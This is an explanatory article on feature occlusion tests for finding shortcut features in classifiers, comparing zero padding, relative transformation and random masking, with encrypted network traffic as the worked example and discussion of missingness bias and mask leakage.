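# Feature occlusion as a test of whether a classifier relies on shortcuts: zero padding, relative transformation and random masking

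## What is a feature occlusion test?

A feature occlusion test is a way to find out which parts of its input a machine-learning classifier depends on. The tester hides or alters one part of the input, runs the classifier on the altered data, and compares its accuracy with its accuracy on the original data. If accuracy falls a lot, testers usually conclude that the classifier was using that part. Statisticians have run versions of the test on tables of medical data, computer-vision researchers on photographs, and network researchers on recorded internet traffic.

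A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It learns from examples that each carry a label giving their correct category. A feature is any part or property of an input that the classifier could use, such as a patch of an image, a patient's blood pressure or two bytes in a network message. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Developers normally measure it on held-out data, labelled examples that they kept out of training.

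A classifier can score 95% on held-out data by using a feature that does not predict the label anywhere else. Developers usually make the held-out set by splitting one collection at random, so any accident in how they gathered the data appears in both the training and held-out sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

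They also built a toy version. In their training images, stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. A small neural network trained on these images did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once the positions varied. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules get the same score on test images that follow the training pattern, so accuracy on those images can't be used to determine which rule the network learned.

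A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions where people mean to use the classifier. (Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the feature it uses.) Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise the bird by its own appearance, but good evidence if the aim is to sort birds by habitat. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since water birds spend more time near water. Others come from data collection, as when one photographer signed all the water bird photographs and none of the land bird ones.

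### The accuracy drop

Reliance is the degree to which a given trained model's predictions depend on a feature. It belongs to the model and not to the data: Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, stress that two models can predict about equally well while using entirely different information. The occlusion test estimates reliance from the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the occluded inputs:

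drop = Acc(f; X, Y) − Acc(f; m(X), Y)

Here f is the trained classifier, X the test inputs, Y their labels, and m the function that alters only the chosen feature. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, but only 610 after m alters one feature. Its accuracy drops by 0.95 − 0.61 = 0.34, or 34 percentage points. The drop is negative if the classifier does better without the feature.

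Fisher and colleagues use a ratio instead of the difference in the formula above. They divide the model's expected loss (its average error, by whatever measure the analyst picks) with the feature scrambled by its expected loss with the feature intact. If the loss is the error rate, the classifier in the example goes from 5% to 39%, a ratio of 7.8. A weaker classifier whose error rises from 40% to 74% loses the same 34 points of accuracy, but its ratio is only 1.85. Neither measure is wrong, but they can rank two classifiers differently, and a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy.

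The formula applies the same trained model f to both versions of the data. Some researchers instead train a new model for each occlusion, so the subtraction compares two different classifiers.

Nothing in the formula says what m should be. The tester has to choose it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, a study of encrypted network traffic, used three versions side by side:

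- Zero padding overwrites the feature with zeros.
- Relative transformation replaces absolute values with differences between neighbouring items, such as adjacent packets.
- Random masking replaces the feature with random values that have no connection to the label.

Fisher and colleagues' definition requires the alteration to remove all of the feature's information about the outcome while keeping the overall distribution of its values unchanged. Zero padding removes the information, but a column of zeros has a very different distribution from the original. Relative transformation replaces the values with differences, which may still predict the outcome, and this is partly why people use them. Random masking can meet both requirements if the tester draws the random values from the right distribution.

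### Network traffic as the running case

Data crosses the internet in packets, which are small bundles of bytes. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and a header, which holds the information machines need to deliver it. A flow is the set of packets sent in both directions over one network connection, though some researchers use "flow" for one direction only and call the two-way exchange a session. A traffic classifier tries to identify what produced a packet or flow, for example which mobile app or website, or whether the source was malware. Network operators want this information for security and for managing capacity.

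Older methods searched the payload for recognisable text, but encryption ended most of that. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a critical survey with its own experiments, that under TLS 1.3, a modern version of the protocol that secures web connections, the same content produces different scrambled bytes each time. An observer can learn nothing from those bytes except how many there are. But the network still has to read the addresses to deliver a packet, and anyone watching the line can see each packet's size and timing. So a classifier of encrypted traffic has little to work with besides headers, sizes and timing.

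Most header fields exist to run the network, and several can predict the label for reasons unrelated to the app or website. The sequence number, acknowledgment number, timestamp option and window size are part of TCP, the protocol that many connections use to deliver data completely and in order.

| Field | What it is for | How it could give the label away |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Identify the sending and receiving machines | In one collection, an app may always contact the same servers |
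| Port numbers | Identify the program or service on each machine | A service may keep the same port throughout the recording |
| Server name indication (SNI) | Names the website that the client wants, often without encryption | Dataset builders often use it to assign the labels |
| Sequence and acknowledgment numbers | Keep track of which bytes each side has sent and received | They start from a random value and climb slowly, so their leading digits mark one connection |
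| Timestamp option | Carries the sender's clock value and echoes the other side's, to measure round-trip time | The leading digits barely change within a connection |
| Window size | States how much data the sender is willing to receive | It varies with bandwidth and congestion during the recording |
| Checksum | Lets the receiver detect damaged bytes | It changes with the bytes it covers and has no meaning of its own |
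| Time to live (TTL) | Limits how many routers a packet can pass, which prevents endless loops | It reflects the route through the network |

Wang and colleagues sort these suspect features into three groups. One group, data-leakage identifiers, consists of fields that can reveal the label almost directly because of how a dataset's builders collected or labelled the data. These fields are the SNI, IP addresses and port numbers; traffic researchers call the last two strong identification information (SII). If the builders labelled each flow by its SNI, a classifier that uses the SNI is effectively reading the label from its input. The SNI may also be unavailable later, because the IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, an internet specification published in March 2026, gives clients a way to encrypt the message that contains it.

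Relative artifacts are the sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps. Their absolute values reflect the particular machine or connection, but the difference between two sequence numbers gives the length of a packet, and the difference between two timestamps gives the time between packets. Relative transformation is meant for these fields and would make little sense for a port number.

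Task-agnostic fields are window size, checksum and time to live, which Wang and colleagues consider largely unrelated to the classification task. They use window size as their example, comparing recordings of the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and on a 10 Mbps network with lost packets and a delay of about 200 milliseconds. They measured how far each field's distribution had shifted using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. It was 2.36 for window size, 0.53 for TCP flags (single-bit signals such as "open the connection") and 0.06 for TCP length. A classifier that had learned typical window sizes on the fast network would therefore receive rather different ones on the slow network. The evidence for the checksum is weaker, since Wang and colleagues saw it vary less with the environment and argued instead that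 it has no meaning for the task.

This grouping is a matter of judgement, and others group the fields differently. Wickramasinghe and colleagues put timestamps with window size, because both depend on when and how the traffic was recorded. They put sequence numbers with the IP header checksum, because both can identify a single connection. On their account, these identifying fields do harm only when developers split one connection into several samples and parts of it end up in both the training set and the test set, so the shortcut comes from the data split as much as from the field. Wang and colleagues warn against banning any field outright. The SNI, for example, may be a valid signal for identifying apps but a fragile one for detecting malware, because attackers can change it to avoid detection.

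### Where the test comes from

The best-known forerunner of feature occlusion is permutation importance, which *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced together with the classifier of that name. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, each trained on a random sample of the data. Breiman took the examples that a given tree had not seen in training, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree. He did this for every tree, counted the votes, and reported the percentage rise in the error rate. One of his datasets held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, with party as the label. Shuffling the votes on a single issue tripled the error. He then trained a forest on that issue alone and got an error of 4.3%, about as good as with all 16, so in this case a different check supported the shuffling result.

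Fisher and colleagues list earlier studies, from the late 1990s, that added noise to the inputs of neural networks for the same purpose. But Breiman's version was the one that spread, and Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count the random forest's importance measure among the milestones of their field.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to study a question close to the shortcut problem in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left a nearby ball visible, the network predicted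 "tennis ball". Their method produces a map of one image, whereas the accuracy drop is averaged over a whole test set, but the reasoning is the same. The square does not have to be grey. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues had switched to a patch of random pixel values by 2014.

Two recent studies of traffic classification use the test. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 occlusion experiments on two classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, and retrained the model for each occlusion. Wang and colleagues use occlusion as a supporting check in BiasSeeker, their framework for finding shortcuts. BiasSeeker first ranks header fields by their statistical association with the label, without using a classifier. People who know the protocols then sort the top-ranked fields into the three groups. Afterwards, occlusion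 is used to check whether a classifier's accuracy changes when a suspect field is removed.

### Two inferences

People who run these tests tend to draw two inferences from them.

Some studies take a drop in performance after occlusion to mean that the model relies on the occluded features. Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomise the fields that identify a connection, see accuracy decline, and conclude that the models were relying on those fields as shortcuts. Zeiler and Fergus take the fall in probability when the object is occluded as proof that the network locates it.

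On Fisher and colleagues' scale, a value of 1 means no reliance, in the sense that the loss stays the same when the feature is scrambled. That is fine as a definition. But if reliance means that the model's predictions depend on the feature, the absence of a drop in accuracy does not establish that there is no reliance, because predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if a classifier gets 40 inputs newly wrong after the occlusion and another 40 newly right, the drop is zero.

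Both inferences are plausible, but either can fail. Molnar and colleagues warn that shuffling one feature without its correlated features creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so part of a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same after a feature the model used is removed, if other parts of the input carry the same information. There is usually no independent record of what a model relies on to check either inference against. Showing that a feature is a shortcut, and not just that the model relies on it, requires another kind of evidence, because a shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the label in other data, and the occluded inputs m(X) come from the same collection as X.

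## What does replacing a feature with zeros do?

Here is the 20-byte TCP header of a made-up packet, with each byte as a pair of hexadecimal characters, before and after a tester applies zero padding to the window size:

```
before: C3 50 01 BB 5A 10 7C 3E 91 02 44 D8 50 18 FA F0 3B 7E 00 00
after:  C3 50 01 BB 5A 10 7C 3E 91 02 44 D8 50 18 00 00 3B 7E 00 00
```

The window size occupies the fifteenth and sixteenth bytes, and FA F0 stands for 64,240. The tester sets these two bytes to zero in every packet of the test set and runs the classifier again. The header keeps its length, and the other fields keep their positions. The last two bytes, the urgent pointer, were already zero, as they are in most packets. Zeroing them would change nothing here, so accuracy would not drop, however much weight the classifier gives to those positions.

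In a table of numbers, the tester writes 0 down a whole column. The result depends on whether this happens before or after standardisation, a common preparation step that subtracts the column's mean from each value and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the window sizes in the training data have a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000:

| Flow | Window size | Standardised value | Value if the tester zeroes first | Value if the tester standardises first |
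|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 30,000 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 45,000 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |

Zeroing the window size before standardising it gives the model a value three standard deviations below the mean, while zeroing it after standardising gives the model the mean window size, 30,000, for every flow. Both count as zero padding, so a study needs to state the order.

### Zero is a value

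Zero has a specific meaning in many protocols. A TCP receiver sets its window to 0 when it has no room left and the other side must stop sending. A flow in which every packet has a window of 0 while data keeps arriving is therefore off-distribution, meaning that its combination of values is unlike anything in the training data. In UDP over IPv4, a checksum of 0 means that the sender did not compute one.

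Replacing an image pixel with zero makes it black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score the importance of each feature, calls the zero default "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features. A score computed against black mixes up how much a pixel matters with how far it is from black. Using the average instead is not obviously neutral either, since the average image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey rectangle.

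### What a trained model does with the zero

In a fixed-model test, the tester trains the model once, on the original data, so the model processes a zero like any other number rather than as a marker for "missing".

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class by whether the total passes a threshold. Zeroing a feature deletes its term. This removes any information the term carried, but it also shifts every total by the term's average size, which can itself cause errors. Suppose a feature equals 30,000 in every flow, so it can't help distinguish them, and has a weight of 0.001. Zeroing it takes 30 off every total. If the totals normally lie within 10 of the threshold, all the flows end up in one class. Replacing the feature with its mean would leave the totals and the predictions unchanged.

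A neural network's response to zeros can be harder to predict. Traffic classifiers usually take a fixed number of bytes, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that all the raw-byte studies they surveyed cut long inputs and pad short ones to fit. If the padding consists of zeros, the network has seen many zeros in training, where they marked the end of a packet. Zeroing a payload may then make a long packet look like a short one.

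A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. Replacing a feature with a constant, such as zero, gives every input the same result on any test of that feature. Suppose a small tree for detecting malware first tests whether the window size is below 1,000. If it is, the tree labels the input "malware". If not, the tree tests whether the average packet is shorter than 200 bytes, and labels the input "malware" if it is and "benign" if it isn't.

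The test set has 500 malware flows and 500 benign ones. The window question flags 300 of the malware flows and no benign ones. The length question correctly classifies 180 of the remaining 200 malware flows and 470 of the 500 benign flows, which brings the total to 950 correct answers. Suppose also that 240 of the 300 malware flows with small windows have short packets, so the length question would have flagged them too.

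| Window size in the test data | What the tree does | Correct | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Asks both questions as needed | 950 | none |
| 0 in every flow | Labels everything malware | 500 | 45 points |
| 65,535 in every flow | Sends everything to the length question | 890 | 6 points |

Both occlusions use the same tree, feature and test flows. Any fill below 1,000 gives a drop of 45 points, and any fill of 1,000 or more gives a drop of 6. The 45-point drop comes almost entirely from benign flows, which the tree had classified by packet length but which no longer reach that test. I would not call 6 points the true reliance either, since it depends on how well packet length happens to substitute for the missing window. But a tester who tries two fill values and gets 45 and 6 at least knows that the result depends heavily on the fill.

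The ranking of features can change too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for linear models. They studied a popular test of attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input matters. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's output falls. The best methods score each pixel by its weight times its value when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but by its weight alone when the test adds random noise instead.

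Which pixel looks more important can depend on how the pixels are altered. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of two pixels, the first with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and the second with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.8. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, so the second looks more important. Adding noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1.0 and 0.25, so the first looks more important. Picard and colleagues saw the same instability in a real image classifier, where the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels.

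### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name missingness bias to errors caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the original content. They cut 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches. One of their models was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture, so they had to fill the removed patches with a colour and used black.

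On intact photographs, ResNet-50 spread its predictions about evenly over the ImageNet categories. When black squares covered half of each photograph, its predictions were concentrated in a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blackened the least eye-catching patches first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, they were largely unrelated to what was still visible. A big drop in performance after blackening a quarter of a photograph is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on that particular quarter.

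Jain and colleagues got closely similar results when they replaced black with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but it also hid less, because they could still roughly make out the label of an entirely blurred photograph.

The researchers compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network that turns each patch into a separate item tagged with its position, so a tester can drop the items for unwanted patches. When they dropped patches, the transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread, and it often kept its original answer with large parts of the picture missing. It also did much better than ResNet-50 when they painted patches black, though not as well as when they dropped them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the type of network and some from dropping patches instead of filling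 them.

One of their experiments is close to a shortcut test. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks' predictions about other objects changed. ResNet-50's predictions changed more often than the transformer's. A tester who had only ResNet-50 might conclude that it was using people as a cue for the other objects. That could be partly right, since networks can differ in what they rely on, but missingness bias would produce the same result.

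Later work shows that a transformer is no guarantee. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained one to find tumours in brain scans. Black patches over irrelevant areas pushed its predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour was still in plain view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the occlusion:

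bias = KL(class shares after occlusion ‖ class shares before)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wang and colleagues also applied to window sizes. Their version hides features at random, but a tester can make the same comparison for one chosen feature. The malware tree originally classifies 510 of the 1,000 flows as malware. Replacing the feature with zeros raises this to all 1,000, a divergence of 0.67, while replacing it with 65,535 lowers it to 450, a divergence of about 0.007. The comparison takes little compute and needs no true labels. However, a skew towards one class is only a warning sign, because a model that really uses the feature to recognise one class will also stop predicting that class when the feature is removed.

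Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't change the original model. They fit a linear adjustment to its output scores so that its predictions on occluded inputs match its predictions on the original inputs as closely as possible. This often reduced the bias as much as retraining or redesigning the model. I think it needs care in a test of reliance, because it moves predictions back toward the originals, and some may have changed because the model relied on the occluded feature. They also tried the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a widely used tree-based classifier, and it seemed to make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

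Researchers have not settled how much the choice of fill matters in practice. Picard and colleagues gave image models pictures containing only the fill. A neutral fill should produce nearly equal scores for every class, but for most fills the models confidently predicted particular classes. None of the existing fills they tried both removed the information and kept the picture close to the training data. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a study of medical images, found that the results of its occlusion tests varied with the fill, and its authors abandoned such tests as a measure of attribution quality in their setting.

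*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares twelve reference images for an attribution method. For one model, the scores on a pixel-removal measure were 0.5373 with zeros, 0.5369 with the average colour, 0.5374 with a random colour and 0.5638 with blur. This suggests that swapping one constant colour for another may change little for some models and measures. It doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the scores compare reference images inside an attribution method and don't measure a classifier's drop in accuracy.

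### What the zeros leave behind

Zero padding removes a feature's value but can leave its position, presence and length, as the SNI shows. The name "example.com" takes up 11 bytes, and the two bytes before it hold the number 11. Zeroing only the name leaves that number in place. Zeroing both leaves a run of 13 zeros, along with the length fields of the surrounding message. The length still distinguishes "example.com" from "wikipedia.org", though not from a name of equal length. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that Firefox puts the SNI earlier in the message than Chromium does, so its position can also reveal information about the browser. If some flows have no SNI, the zeros show which flows had one.

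Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory of this kind of leak for computer vision in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They studied tests that remove the most important pixels of each image and then retrain the classifier. The pattern of removed pixels, or mask, differs from image to image. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method will mark the object's pixels, and removing them leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained classifier can get the answer from the hole.

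They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the filled image gives about the class. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give once the mask is known, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. This third term is zero if the mask is visible in the filled image, as it is when the fill is a recognisable constant, and everything the mask reveals about the class then counts towards the result.

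The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. They had filled the missing pixels with the average colour rather than zero, but any easily recognised constant should have the same problem. To reduce the leak, they replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the mask much harder to detect. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but there is no reason to expect neighbouring fields in a packet header to be.

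In most occlusion tests on traffic, the mask itself doesn't reveal the class. For example, if the tester zeroes the same two bytes in every packet, the mask is always the same. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks chosen independently of the image and the label, so I(C; M), the mutual information between class and mask, is exactly zero. The mask can reveal the class when the occluded field varies in length or is sometimes absent, as with the SNI and the TCP options.

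Wickramasinghe and colleagues guarded against some of this. They tested headers alone by replacing the payload with zeros and padding it to a uniform length. They tested payloads alone by zeroing the headers and removing the TCP options, whose varying length could have affected the result.

In another experiment, they deliberately kept the payload length unchanged. They gave each classifier only encrypted payloads from ten classes, so guessing would score about 0.10, then overwrote every encrypted byte with the constant FF and retrained. ET-BERT's average accuracy stayed at 0.12, but YaTC's rose from 0.30 to 0.39, even though the payloads' original content was gone. Their explanation is that YaTC had already been using payload length, and the encrypted bytes were distracting noise. When they cut the payloads by a quarter and then by half, YaTC's accuracy fell to 0.35 and 0.31, which fits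 that explanation. Zeros might have given a different result from FF, because they would have merged with any zero padding after the payload and hidden where it ended.

### The case for zeros

Zeros are still a reasonable default for many tests. They require no estimate of how the feature normally varies, and a fixed model produces the same output every time, so you don't need to average over repeated tests. Zeros also add no noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger average losses they saw with random masking to the noise in random fills.

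The best argument for using zeros applies to the retrained test, in which the tester trains a new model on the occluded data. A column that is zero in every training example can't help the model predict anything, because a decision tree can't split on it and its term in a linear model is zero whatever the weight. The new model never saw the original values, so it can't have learned to depend on them, and 0 and 65,535 become equally good fills for the malware tree. This argument holds only when the zeros cover the same positions in every input, and zeroing the SNI doesn't meet that condition.

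## What does replacing values with differences do?

Zero padding erases a whole field, but some fields combine an arbitrary part with an informative one, and a tester may want to remove only the arbitrary part. TCP, for example, numbers every byte a sender transmits, and the sequence number in a packet's header is the number of that packet's first byte. Under the IETF's *RFC 9293*, the current TCP standard, each side should start counting from a pseudo-random value, so every sequence number is that value plus the number of bytes sent so far. Similarly, a timestamp is a clock offset plus the time that has passed.

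Relative transformation subtracts neighbouring values, which cancels the start and keeps the change. Suppose one side of a connection sends three packets:

| Packet | Sequence number | Hexadecimal | Difference from previous packet | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000,000 | B2 D0 5E 00 | none | none |
| 2 | 3,000,000,517 | B2 D0 60 05 | 517 | 00 00 02 05 |
| 3 | 3,000,001,965 | B2 D0 65 AD | 1,448 | 00 00 05 A8 |

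All three sequence numbers begin with B2 D0, and later ones will too until the sender has transmitted 41,472 bytes. Two bytes allow 65,536 combinations, so two connections rarely share the same pair. A classifier can therefore use B2 D0 to identify this connection and learn its label, which helps it on the test set if packets from one flow end up in both the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues say they transform the field because of these constant leading digits. The differences, 517 and 1,448, are the payload sizes of packets 1 and 2 and no longer contain B2 D0.

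For a model that reads raw bytes, the transformed field starts with 00 00. In a fixed-model test, this amounts to zero padding the high bytes, so unfamiliar zeros may also cause part of the drop in performance here.

The method assumes that the starting value is noise and that the increments are legitimate evidence for the label. Both assumptions can fail.

### Is the starting value noise?

Initial sequence numbers are mostly unpredictable by design. The TCP standard recommends adding a clock reading to a scrambled function of the addresses, the ports and a secret key, so that an outsider can't predict the result. But malware that builds its own packets doesn't have to follow the standard. If it always starts from the same number, that number is good evidence for a malware detector, and subtraction removes it.

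Timestamps are less reliable. *RFC 7323* (Borman, 2014), the specification of the timestamp option, recommends a random offset for each connection, but warns that a naive implementation may reveal how long the machine has been running. Suppose a phone's clock ticks once per millisecond, and researchers record a chat app on Monday and a video app at the same hour on Tuesday. The timestamps in the two recordings differ by about 86,400,000, so a classifier can tell the apps apart by the day they were recorded. The starting value predicts the label in this dataset, but removing it is still right, because the tester only needs it to contain nothing that the classifier should be using.

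### Are the increments legitimate?

Payload sizes may not be safe to keep. Wang and colleagues found that the distribution of TCP lengths hardly differed between a fast network and a slow one, but sizes can change for reasons other than network speed.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied one such change in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*. Websites are moving to a key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers, which enlarges the key material in the client's opening message from 32 bytes to 1,216. If the 517-byte packet in the example held that message, the message would grow to about 1,700 bytes. It would no longer fit into one packet, which has room for 1,448 bytes, so the first difference would change from 517 to 1,448 even though the website was the same.

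The researchers recorded visits to 195 websites with the old and the new key exchange, trained classifiers on the old traffic, and tested them on both:

| Classifier | Accuracy on old traffic | Accuracy on new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 0.7731 | 0.1919 |
| ET-BERT | 0.9316 | 0.6255 |
| YaTC | 1.0000 | 0.3582 |

CUMUL is the most relevant because it works from packet lengths and directions. ET-BERT and YaTC read raw bytes, so their accuracy may have dropped for other reasons too. When Li and colleagues trained and tested them on the new traffic, ET-BERT and YaTC were about as accurate as before, so the traffic still identified the websites, but through different values. In a separate comparison using one neural network, packet length was the best single feature, but its advantage shrank as the share of new traffic grew. Some of these lengths are shortcuts for a classifier that has to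 work throughout the transition, and relative transformation preserves them.

Taking time differences is less certain to remove shortcuts. If a sender waits for a reply before sending its next packet, the difference between the two timestamps includes a round trip across the network. If one app was recorded over a fast link and another over a slow one, their time differences will differ regardless of what the apps do. Subtraction removes the clock offset, but a classifier can still use the difference in link speed as a shortcut.

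Differences also still depend on the clock's speed. Borman allows anything from one tick per millisecond to one per second, so a gap of 200 milliseconds is a difference of 200 on a machine whose clock ticks every millisecond and 20 on one whose clock ticks every 10 milliseconds. If the classes come from different kinds of device, the classifier may be able to recognise the device from the size of the differences.

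### Doing the subtraction

Sequence numbers run up to 4,294,967,295 and then return to zero, which complicates subtraction. If a packet with 517 bytes of payload has the number 4,294,967,000, the sender's next packet has the number 221. Ordinary subtraction gives −4,294,966,779. Adding 4,294,967,296, the number of possible values, gives the correct 517. But a tester can't do this to every negative result, because the number may really go backwards when a sender repeats a lost packet, and a step of −1,448 would become more than 4 billion. The usual solution is to treat results in the upper half of the range as negative.

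The first packet has no predecessor, so the transformation sets its value to zero. If the original value stayed, a classifier that sees the whole flow could add the differences to it and recover every sequence number. The zero affects a fair share of the input in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which use only the first five packets of each flow.

A flow also contains packets from both sides, and each side counts from its own start. Here are four packets in the order in which they crossed the network:

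| Sender | Sequence number | Minus the previous packet | Minus the same sender's previous packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 3,000,000,000 | none | none |
| Server | 1,200,000,000 | −1,800,000,000 | none |
| Client | 3,000,000,517 | 1,800,000,517 | 517 |
| Server | 1,200,001,448 | −1,799,999,069 | 1,448 |

Subtracting the previous packet's value, regardless of its direction, leaves the gap between the two starting values. This gap, about 1.8 billion, stays nearly constant throughout the connection and identifies it about as well as B2 D0 did. To avoid this, the tester has to subtract within each direction. Wang and colleagues use two-way flows and define the operation as a difference between adjacent packets, which doesn't make clear which of the two columns applies.

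A tester needs to transform the acknowledgment numbers along with the sequence numbers. The server acknowledges the client's first packet by sending back 3,000,000,517, the number of the next byte it expects. If the tester transforms only the sequence numbers, the server's packets still reveal the client's starting value.

Some classifiers receive one packet at a time, so there is no neighbouring packet to subtract. A tester could compute the difference from the full recording and write it into the packet, but this would give the classifier information about an earlier packet's size that it didn't have before. The operation would then add information as well as hide it, and accuracy might even rise.

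### Three operations under one name

Wang and colleagues describe relative transformation in more than one way. Their definition uses adjacent packets, but the example in their analysis of header fields uses a single packet, subtracting the echoed timestamp it carries from its own timestamp. For their statistical comparison, they use relative fields from Wireshark, a program that decodes recorded traffic.

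In an example from Borman's specification, machine A sends three blocks of data with timestamps 1, 5 and 65, pausing before the last one. Machine B acknowledges them with timestamps 127, 131 and 191.

| Operation | A's packets | B's packets |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the same sender's previous timestamp | none, 4, 60 | none, 4, 60 |
| Subtract the echoed timestamp | −119, −122, −66 | 126, 126, 126 |
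| Subtract the same sender's first timestamp | 0, 4, 64 | 0, 4, 64 |

Subtracting the echo means subtracting a reading of one clock from a reading of another. B's packets all get 126, which is the offset between the clocks plus any delay. With random offsets, this number could be very large, different for each connection and nearly constant within it. That is the sort of value the transformation should remove. The packet that opens a connection has nothing to echo, so its echo field should be zero and the subtraction leaves its timestamp unchanged.

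The Wireshark fields are measured from the start of the connection. According to Wireshark's *TCP Relative Sequence Numbers*, the program subtracts the first captured number, so the sequence numbers in the first example become 0, 517 and 1,965. Over a whole flow, these totals hold the same information as the differences, since you can calculate one from the other. But they give different information about a single packet, because 1,965 is how much the sender had already sent and 1,448 is the size of one packet.

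The replacement for the timestamp is a different measurement. Wireshark defines "time_relative" as the time since the first packet in the connection, and calculates it from the recording machine's clock, not from the timestamp option. Wireshark has a separate field for the time since the previous packet.

### What adjusted mutual information measures

Wang and colleagues also checked the transformation without a classifier, by measuring how strongly each field is associated with the label before and after. Plain mutual information is a poor measure here because it tends to rise with the number of distinct values. *FastAMI* (2023), which studies faster ways to compute a version corrected for this, explains the problem. For example, if each of 1,000 packets has its own sequence number, the number identifies the packet and therefore its label, even if the labels are random.

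Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I(X; Y)]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I(X; Y)])

X is the field and Y is the label. I is their mutual information, and E[I] is its average over random shuffles of the data. H is entropy, the uncertainty about a value, measured here in bits. With 1,000 unique sequence numbers and two equally common labels, I is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after any shuffle, so the numerator, I − E[I], is zero, and so is the AMI.

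Wang and colleagues computed AMI packet by packet, after grouping very unevenly distributed numerical values into ranges. They then subtracted the relative field's AMI from the original field's. The difference was largest for malware data, especially for timestamps, and smallest for VPN data, where the original and relative sequence and acknowledgment numbers had about the same AMI. In data from encrypted apps, relative timestamps were also less associated with the label than the originals, and the difference was larger in datasets recorded on Android and iOS. Wang and colleagues suspect that the operating systems' network software causes this larger difference, and that malware families may have fixed or correlated timing patterns.

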